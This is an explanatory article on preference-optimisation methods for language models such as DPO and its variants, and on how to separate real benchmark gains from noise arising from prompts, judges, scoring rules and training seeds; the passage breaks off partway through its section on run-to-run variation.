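# Whether preference-optimisation gains hold across model sizes and families, and how to tell them from noise

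## What preference optimisation does and what counts as a gain

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of large language models. Developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers with one marked as better. They then train the model to write answers more like the better one and less like the other. Since 2023 researchers have proposed dozens of methods for doing this, and each paper usually has a table in which the new method beats older ones. The margin is often a point or two on a benchmark, measured on one or two models trained once each. It is hard to tell from such a table whether the margin would recur on a larger model, on another developer's model, or even on a second run of the same experiment.

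### From pretrained model to preference pairs

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document fluently, but it has no special tendency to answer questions. Developers add that tendency through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good example answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that SFT is limited because the model learns only from correct answers, and nothing in the data marks what to avoid. Good examples are also expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. Developers can collect these judgements as preference pairs.

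In the classic recipe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers choose between them. Many developers now use another model to choose. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), for example, drew five answers per prompt from the model to be trained, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring answer as the better and the lowest as the worse.

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, so that the better answer in each pair tends to score higher. They then have the language model write new answers and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. A penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones it was trained on.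 The procedure works, but it uses a lot of computing resources and is sensitive to its settings. Xiao and colleagues count four networks that must be in memory at once.

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it is now the usual baseline for new methods. Developers also still use it in practice. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a close variant. He thinks DPO is a good way to train a solid model, but not the best possible model.

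### The DPO loss and its variants

The derivation is short, and it explains why the loss has the shape it has. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$) that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

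$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But preference data never require the reward of a single answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, puts the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in reward matters, both answers share the same $Z(x)$, and so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all the pairs:

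$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of the better answer under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the frozen reference model. The second is the same ratio for the worse answer. Training increases the logarithm of the first ratio minus the logarithm of the second. The coefficient $\beta$ scales this difference, $\sigma$ converts the result into the probability of the recorded preference, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

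A small β permits more drift from the reference. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, the loss on that pair drops to 0.22 with β at 1, and there is little left to gain from it. With β at 0.1 the same change only lowers the loss to 0.63, so the model has to move much further from the reference before the loss flattens out.

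Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the better answer and pushes down that of the worse one, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall while *both* answers become less probable, as long as the worse one falls faster. Lambert shows this pattern in a training run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model.

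Most later methods alter one or two pieces of this formula. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the two logarithms of fractions above, so that DPO is $-\log\sigma(\beta h_w - \beta h_l)$. Four variants come up constantly:

- IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) uses a squared loss, $\big(h_w - h_l - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$, which pulls the gap towards a fixed target set by $\tau$ and penalises overshooting it, whereas the DPO loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows.
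- SimPO (Simple Preference Optimisation) drops the reference policy, replaces each $h$ with $a$, the answer's log-probability divided by its length in tokens, and demands a margin $\gamma$: $-\log\sigma(\beta a_w - \beta a_l - \gamma)$.
- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation) needs no pairs: it takes single answers marked good or bad and compares each one's $\beta h$ with a reference point based on the model's average drift.
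- ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimisation) adds to the SFT loss a term $-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\tfrac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\big)$, where an answer's odds are $p/(1-p)$ and $p$ is its length-normalised probability. It uses no reference policy and, in its original form, no separate SFT stage.

Meng and colleagues argue for SimPO by pointing to a mismatch in DPO. DPO optimises a ratio to a reference policy, but a model generating text roughly follows average log-probability per token, with no reference policy involved. When they checked a DPO-trained model on its own training pairs, the better answer had the higher average log-probability only about half the time. This is a plausible motive for a new loss, but whether that loss produces a better model has to be measured.

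### The usual measures

Five benchmarks appear often in this literature. Three use a language model as a judge to rate answers or choose between them, and two use a fixed rule.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Who or what scores | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Judge, against an answer by GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Judge, against an answer by an early GPT-4 | Win rate |
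| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Judge, one answer at a time | Mean rating from 1 to 10 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Rule: is the final answer right? | Per cent correct |
| IFEval | 541 | Rule: programs that check 25 types of instruction | Per cent followed |

On AlpacaEval 2 the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, so a model level with GPT-4 Turbo would score 50%. Judges tend to favour long answers, which makes the raw win rate easy to inflate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, the paper fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the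 identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with the length difference set to zero. With this correction, the same two requests gave 41.9% and 51.6%, reducing the gap from 41.4 percentage points to 9.7.

Arena-Hard has harder and more technical prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 queries that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. They sorted the queries into topics, had a language model grade them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for 500 in total. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order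 swapped, because judges also tend to favour an answer for its position. Each model therefore receives 1,000 judgements.

MT-Bench is an older and smaller benchmark, introduced by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote ten questions by hand in each of eight categories, from roleplay to maths, and gave each question a follow-up. The judge usually grades one answer at a time, and Zheng and colleagues warned that this may miss subtle differences between two models. The warning looks justified, because when Meng and colleagues applied nine preference methods to an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B model, the resulting models all scored between 6.2 and 6.6 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the starting model scored 6.2.

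Rule-based benchmarks don't depend on a judge's preferences, but they cover less. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, gives the size of the test set as a round 1,000, but the released file has 1,319 problems. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning. Preference optimisation sometimes reduces a model's abilities, a side effect known as the alignment tax, and researchers often use GSM8K to check for it.

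IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines four scores. Two measure the share of prompts on which a model follows *every* instruction, and two measure the share of individual instructions it follows. Each pair has a strict version and a loose one that forgives things like stray formatting. For the same set of GPT-4 answers, the four scores ranged from 76.9% to 85.4%. If a paper reports "IFEval accuracy" without specifying the score, the result can therefore be ambiguous by more than eight points, several times the size of many claimed gains. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still uses IFEval, alongside IFBench, a newer and harder test with 58 types of constraint.

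### Two kinds of gain

Researchers use "gain" for two different comparisons. The gain over the starting model is the score after preference optimisation minus the score of the SFT or instruct model before it. The gain over a rival method is the score of one preference method minus the score of another, when both are applied to the same starting model with the same data.

A gain over the starting model can be much larger than a gain over another preference-optimisation method. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.7% for the SFT model, 23.4% after DPO and 24.1% after ORPO. DPO therefore gained 16.7 percentage points over the starting model, while ORPO gained 0.7 points over DPO.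 Across the benchmark's 805 prompts, those gains are equivalent to about 134 and six verdicts changing from loss to win.

The gain over SFT also holds on two other measures, but ORPO's lead over DPO does not. For the same models, the raw win rate was 4.5% for SFT, 20.0% for DPO and 17.8% for ORPO. On Arena-Hard, they scored 3.5%, 17.5% and 15.3%. Both methods are still far above SFT, but DPO leads ORPO by 2.2 points on each of these measures, so a paper could present either method as the better one by choosing which measure to report.

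The ORPO results show why the condition about a shared starting model matters. The ORPO model that reached 24.1% is a two-stage version, which Gorbatovski and colleagues made by running SFT first and then applying only the preference part of the ORPO loss. ORPO as originally designed starts directly from the pretrained model, and in that form it reached 14.8%, which is 8.6 points below DPO. Both results are valid comparisons of ORPO with DPO, but the second mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of leaving out a training stage, so the difference does not count as a gain or deficit over a rival in the sense above.

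Gains over the starting model also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how good that model was. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on a different dataset, UltraChat, the same pretrained Llama started from 10.3% instead of 6.7%. Almost any sensible preference method will improve a weak starting model. When Meng and colleagues tested nine methods on the base version of Mistral 7B, all nine beat the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2. There is now little dispute that preference optimisation can raise these scores.

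The disagreements are mostly about how preference-optimisation methods compare with each other. On that same Mistral model, Meng and colleagues report 8.4% for SFT, 15.1% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO, so switching from DPO to SimPO would add nearly as much as DPO adds over SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who gave eight methods the same pipeline and search over settings, conclude that the advantages claimed for various methods often disappear, although they do find one broad class of losses ahead of another on some models. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. A developer choosing a loss function needs to know who is right, and even a large gain over the starting model doesn't help with that choice.

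This kind of gain is also harder to measure. The starting score cancels out, leaving a small difference between two large numbers, each with its own uncertainty. In the Llama example, the 0.7-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty Gorbatovski and colleagues report for either score.

A difference of that size may come from the methods, but it can also come from error, which has three main sources. The first is the evaluation, because a benchmark has a limited number of prompts and a judge can be inconsistent or biased. The second is the training run, because the same method with a different seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data) produces a somewhat different model. The third is tuning, because results depend on which learning rates and values of β the researchers tried for each method and how they chose the settings to report.

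## Error from prompts, judges and scoring

A benchmark score is an average over one particular set of prompts, and another set of the same size and difficulty would give a slightly different average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The score is then an estimate of the average over the whole pool, which is what researchers want to know. Benchmark prompts aren't really drawn at random, since Arena-Hard's developers, for example, deliberately chose hard ones, but the assumption gives a usable estimate of how far a score would move if someone wrote a similar benchmark from scratch.

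### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would win on a share $p$ of the whole pool. The verdict on a single prompt is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It therefore lies $1-p$ above the average with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$, which gives a variance of

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging $n$ independent verdicts divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of the result:

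$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For three common benchmarks the formula gives these values, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at 20% or 80% | 95% interval at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 1.8 | 1.4 | ±3.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | ±4.4 |
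| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | 1.1 | ±2.7 |

Many published gains are smaller than the intervals in the last column. Adding prompts narrows these intervals slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. A benchmark would need 10,000 prompts to reduce the standard error at 50% to half a percentage point.

The formula agrees well with intervals computed by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score many times. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) built a software package that runs several judge-based benchmarks with interchangeable judges, and they computed intervals from 1,000 such recalculations. Olmo 3 7B Think scored 54% on AlpacaEval (interval 51% to 58%), 53% on the original Arena-Hard (48% to 57%) and 71% on MT-Bench (65% to 78%), which has only 80 questions.

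When a benchmark gives fractional scores, researchers should calculate the error from the measured variance of the scores instead of $p(1-p)$. AlpacaEval's verdicts are probabilities, which vary less than zeros and ones with the same average, so the formula overstates the error. In the Llama experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the DPO model's raw win rate of 20.0% has a reported error of 1.18 points, whereas the formula gives 1.41.

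The other correction, for clustering, usually makes the error larger. MT-Bench has two questions per conversation and Arena-Hard has two verdicts per prompt, so the results within each pair are not independent. If the two Arena-Hard verdicts on a prompt always agreed, the benchmark would contain only 500 independent observations, and an analyst who counted 1,000 would report a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 2.2. Miller gives a formula that accounts for correlation within clusters. When he applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

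### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

For length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of 0.84 points for ORPO and 0.85 for DPO, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. ORPO's lead over DPO is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +3.0, which makes it indistinguishable from noise. DPO's gain over the SFT model is clearly distinguishable from noise, at 16.7 points with a standard error of 0.95, or more than 17 standard errors.

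The independent-error formula is wasteful, though, when both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for almost any model and others are hard for almost any model. This variation in difficulty adds to the error of each score, but it largely cancels when one subtracts the two models' scores prompt by prompt. The paired standard error takes account of this through the covariance, a measure of how far the two models' scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt:

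$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on a prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Miller calls the reduction free because it requires only the scores on individual prompts, with no extra prompts or computation.

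An invented example with GSM8K shows how much this can matter. One model solves 1,075 of the 1,319 problems and another solves 1,055, a gap of 1.5 points. The unpaired error is also about 1.5 points, so the gap looks like noise. But if the models disagree on only 100 problems, with the first alone solving 60 and the second alone solving 40, the paired error is 0.76 points, because the other 1,219 problems don't help separate the models. The gap is now two standard errors, just enough for significance at the usual 5% level, meaning that equally good models would show a gap this large less than one time in twenty. If they disagreed on 240 problems, split 130 to 110, the gap would still be 1.5 points but the paired error would be 1.2, and the result would again be inconclusive.

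Pairing the scores by prompt is unlikely to make ORPO's 0.7-point lead in the Llama experiment significant. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores would reduce the error from 1.2 to 0.85 points, which is still more than the lead. The correlation would have to exceed 0.91 for the lead to be significant. DPO's lead of 2.2 points on the raw win rate isn't significant with the unpaired error of 1.7 points, but it would be with a correlation above about 0.54. The correlations can't be calculated from the published averages and errors. They could be calculated quickly from the scores for each prompt, which researchers who compare preference methods should release.

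Reported errors may also leave out some of the uncertainty. For Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 24.5% for IPO with an error of 0.06 points, while the raw win rates for Mistral models have errors of 1.2 to 1.3 points. A sample of 805 prompts can hardly give an estimate that precise. The 0.06 figure probably measures only the spread of the regression's predictions and leaves out the uncertainty in the regression itself. Taken at face value, an error that small would make a quarter-point lead look conclusive. The errors of 0.84 and 0.85 points for Llama may be too small for the same reason, in which case ORPO's 0.7-point lead is even weaker evidence.

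### How judge mistakes shrink a difference

The calculations so far take every verdict as correct. Suppose instead that the judge picks the better answer with probability $a$, whichever model wrote it, and that its mistakes on different prompts are independent. Let $p$ now be the share of prompts on which model A's answer really is better. The judge votes for A when A is better and the judge is right, and also when B is better and the judge is wrong, so the observed win rate is

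$$p_{\mathrm{obs}} = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

$$p_{\mathrm{obs}} - 0.5 = (2a-1)(p - 0.5)$$

A judge's mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. A judge with 90% accuracy turns a true win rate of 60% into 58%, and one with 70% accuracy turns it into 54%. The gap from 50% shrinks but the sampling error barely changes, so a study whose judge has accuracy $a$ needs $1/(2a-1)^2$ times as many prompts to detect the same true difference as a study with a perfect judge. At 70% accuracy, this is more than six times as many.

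Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) used such a judge in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, one of the largest comparisons of preference methods. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each of seventeen algorithms and had a Gemma 7B model compare each result with the SFT model on 200 prompts. They put the judge's accuracy at 70% and say a standard calculation showed that 200 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 80% means little, though, because they don't say how large a difference they had in mind.

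If the judge's mistakes are symmetric and independent, we can calculate how large a true gain the test can reliably detect. With 200 prompts, the standard error near 50% is 3.5 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the expected margin above 50% must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time). This is 9.9 points, or an observed win rate of about 60%. Because the judge's mistakes shrink the true margin by a factor of $2a-1 = 0.4$, the true margin must be about 25 points, which means the trained model's answers must be better on about 75% of prompts. The test could therefore detect a large gain over the SFT model but would often miss a moderate one.

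Ranking the seventeen algorithms against each other is much harder, and the win rates alone are too imprecise for a fine ranking. Without pairing, the error of a difference between two of these win rates is about 5 points. By the same reasoning, two methods' true win rates would need to differ by about 35 points to give an 80% chance of telling them apart. Pairing would reduce both figures. Spangher and colleagues also report rewards and word overlap with reference summaries, which order the methods roughly as the win rates do.

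Symmetric mistakes are less harmful than asymmetric ones, because they can hide a real difference between models but can't create a false one. Suppose instead that the judge is right 75% of the time when A's answer is better and 65% of the time when B's is. Its average accuracy on evenly matched models is still 70%, but it would give A a win rate of 55%. Adding prompts only makes this wrong estimate more precise. Judging each pair several times doesn't help either, because repetition averages out random variation in a judge's verdicts but not a consistent preference. Length is the best-known source of such a preference.

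A judge's accuracy is hard to establish because the usual standard is a human vote, and people disagree. Lushtaku and colleagues compared seven judge models with human voters, using 100 English prompts for each of 20 models from a public set of votes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. With JudgeArena's default settings, kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.17. If there are no ties and both parties choose each side equally often, kappa equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is the rate of agreement. Under those assumptions, the best judges agreed with a human vote on 58% or 59% of prompts, compared with 50% expected by chance.

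The judges are probably better than this suggests. When the JudgeArena team annotated 200 French and English prompts themselves, their kappa with the original voters was 0.2. (The paper's text says the judges beat this figure, but the highest value in its results is 0.17.) The 20 models were also fairly close in strength, so many votes were near toss-ups.

A crude model can separate the judge's mistakes from the voters'. If each pair has a truly better answer, and people and judges err independently, then the kappa between two annotators is the product of their values of $2a-1$, where $a$ is an annotator's accuracy. Two equally accurate people with a kappa of 0.2 would each have a value of about 0.45, or an accuracy of 72%. A judge with a kappa of 0.17 against such people would have a value of 0.38 and an accuracy of 69%, close to the 70% that Spangher and colleagues report for their judge.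 The assumptions are too strong for this to be more than a plausibility check, and at the lower end of JudgeArena's range the same calculation gives an accuracy of only 62%.

Averaging over many prompts recovers some of what is lost on each one. In the same experiment, these seven judges' rankings of the 20 models correlated with people's rankings at between 0.67 and 0.78. But the intervals are very wide. For the largest of the three Qwen3.5 judges, with 122 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.69, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.92. Twenty models are too few to show which judge is best on this measure.

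JudgeArena's default judge can also estimate each model's Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings corresponds to a win probability. The estimates differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. A 54-point gap between two models corresponds to a win rate of about 58% for the higher-rated one. An error of that size is tolerable when placing a new model among much stronger and weaker ones, but far too large when choosing between two preference methods that perform similarly.

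### Whether judges and benchmarks agree

If the true quality of the answers is unknown, a weaker check is to replace the judge and see whether the conclusion changes. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They used DPO to train Qwen3 models of five sizes, each under the same nine combinations of learning rate and β, plus a few extra ones at most sizes. They tested the models on four chat benchmarks (Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating) and seven static ones, which have fixed answers or rules. Two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, assessed the same answers with the same instructions.

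The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The second column gives the correlation between the two judges' rankings of the nine shared configurations, averaged over the chat benchmarks. The other two columns give the mean correlation between pairs of benchmarks of the same type, where Qwen3-Next judges the chat group.

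| Qwen3 size | Between the two judges | Between chat benchmarks | Between static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.27 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 4B | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8B | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.95 | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The choice of judge hardly affected the combined ranking for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but it determined the ranking at 0.6 billion. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the answers of such small models may be too similar in quality to tell apart, and they caution against using very small models as stand-ins when choosing settings.

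The two judges agreed less on single benchmarks than on the four combined. Their rankings correlated at 0.52 for 8B and 0.45 for 14B on MT-Bench, and at 0.57 for 8B on the Elo rating. With nine configurations to rank, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from no relation, so these figures are poor evidence of any agreement. Combining the four benchmarks evidently removes much of the noise that separates the judges.

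The high correlations are of limited use for comparing methods. Some configurations were far better than others, with 295 Elo points between the best and the worst at 4B. Two judges can easily rank such different models in the same order and still disagree about a one-point gap. The judges may also share a bias, as Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge. The disagreement at 0.6B is probably a better guide to what happens when models are nearly equal.

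The chat benchmarks agreed with each other at every size, but the static ones mostly did not. At least part of the disagreement between static benchmarks looks real, meaning that a setting that helps one ability can harm another. If DPO settings barely affected the static scores, the correlations between these benchmarks would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 0.24 to 0.33, given 10 to 18 configurations per size. The actual standard deviations were between 0.37 and 0.64, with strong positive and strong negative correlations at the same size. Mahadik and colleagues chose the static benchmarks to cover different abilities and don't regard the disagreement as a defect.

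Agreement between the chat benchmarks also doesn't prove that they measure quality, since their shared judge or similar tasks could produce it. The pattern has exceptions. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced the preference data with UltraFeedback, the two groups were almost level at 8B, at 0.57 for chat and 0.53 for static. On Llama 3.1 8B, three chat benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval correlated negatively with all three, at −0.17 to −0.42. This is a problem because papers on new preference methods often rely on AlpacaEval. Mahadik and colleagues think the cause may be its scoring mechanism, in which the judge produces a single token with no reasoning, but they didn't test this.

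A benchmark's usefulness depends on how widely it separates models as well as how precise it is. GSM8K has a smaller standard error than AlpacaEval, but that does not help to compare two preference methods if neither changes arithmetic performance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) studied the ratio of the spread between models to the fluctuation in scores, using 30 benchmarks and 375 open-weight models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Benchmarks with a higher ratio were more reliable for decisions based on small experiments, and those with less noise gave more accurate predictions from scaling laws, which extrapolate from small models to large ones. Removing noisy subtasks from a benchmark made it more reliable. Averaging over several checkpoints from different points in a model's training also helped consistently. Few papers on preference optimisation average over checkpoints, though the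 checkpoints usually exist.

### Decoding, prompt format and scoring rules

The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. A language model usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how far it strays from the most probable token. The variance of a score therefore has two parts, one from the choice of prompts and one from the model's own randomness. If $x$ is a model's average score on a prompt and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its scores when it answers that prompt repeatedly, the error for $K$ answers per prompt is

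$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}$$

Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Differences between questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance, and randomness in the model's answers contributes 1/6. Drawing two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and drawing four reduces it by half. Drawing more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the questions remains.

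Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against this unless the developer will use the model that way. In his example with true-or-false questions, the model then always gets right the questions it would otherwise get right more than half the time, and always gets the rest wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so sampling more answers per question can't reduce it.

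Sampling temperature can also change the score. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions from one third to 1, the same model averages 67% with normal sampling and 75% at zero temperature. This matters when comparing methods, because one may leave a model's probabilities more concentrated than another. A lower temperature would then help the two models by different amounts, which could change the gap between their scores or even reverse it.

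Benchmarks don't share a convention for sampling temperature. In the experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the models answered at zero temperature on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench the temperature was 0.7 for writing and roleplay, 0.1 for science and humanities, and zero for maths, coding, reasoning and extraction. For the Elo rating, both the model and the judge sampled at 0.6, so a second run would give a somewhat different rating.

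The prompt format also varied. IFEval prompts used each model's chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, while the other static benchmarks used plain text. Plain text is standard for those benchmarks and makes scores comparable with older ones, but it tests a chat model in a different format from the one used in its conversations with users.

Even with the answers and the judge's opinions fixed, the scoring rule can decide who wins. In JudgeArena's default setup, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a win probability:

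$$P(\text{B beats A}) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big)$$

One scoring rule counts 10 against 9 as 57% of a win, and 10 against 1 as 94%. A simpler rule counts each as a full win. Suppose model B scores one point higher than model A on 60% of prompts and five points lower on the rest. B's win rate is 60% under the simpler rule and 42% under the first. Both rules are defensible, since the simpler one measures how often an answer is better and the first also considers by how much. For Arena-Hard, Mahadik and colleagues used another rule, which counts strong preferences three times.

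The wording of the judge's instructions seems to have mattered less in a small test by Lushtaku and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Flash had a kappa of 0.17 with human voters under JudgeArena's instructions and 0.16 under Arena-Hard's, and GPT-5.4 nano had 0.11 under both JudgeArena's and AlpacaEval's. Two sets of instructions with equal kappas can still produce different win rates, because the judge can make the same number of mistakes under each but in favour of different models.

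Differences in judge, instructions, decoding settings or software make it unsafe to copy a rival method's score from an earlier paper. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that JudgeArena's scores aren't comparable with the benchmarks' published leaderboards, or even with scores from other versions of JudgeArena. When a company runs the judge on its own servers, it can also change or retire the model without the researchers' knowledge. A fair comparison needs fresh scores for both methods, produced with the same setup.

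## Variation between training runs

Each method gives a slightly different model with every new seed. If researchers train each method only once, a difference between two models could come from the seeds rather than the methods, even when the evaluation is identical.

### What a seed changes

The seed, which initialises the training program's random-number generator, normally sets the order in which the model trains on the preference pairs. Order matters because each update depends on the weights produced by earlier updates. If training stops before using all the data, the order also determines which pairs the model trains on.

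The seed can set some starting weights too. Many researchers save memory with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, known as an adapter. Some of those matrices start from random values. Full fine-tuning from a fixed SFT model starts every run from the same weights. The seed also affects methods that generate new answers during training, such as reinforcement learning, because they sample those answers at random.

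Two runs with the same seed can still differ a little, because processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of question answering with reinforcement learning, repeating a run with the same seed moved the average score by 0.0010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three seeds for the training data, the standard deviation was 0.0054.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation one at a time. They took five older deep-learning tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis, and trained 200 times for each source while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Random starting weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data. But resampling changed the test examples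 as well as the training examples, and the resulting spread was close to what the size of the test set alone would predict. Much of the variance from resampling therefore came from the limited number of test examples, as does the prompt error described in the previous section.

### A run part and a prompt part

An error bar computed over prompts doesn't measure variation between training runs. *AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of SimPO, reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 33.0% for AlphaPO and 29.7% for SimPO, both trained from Mistral 7B Instruct. The standard deviations, about 1.4 points, are computed over prompts, and the scores come from each method's best run, so these figures don't show whether another AlphaPO run would score 33% or 30%.

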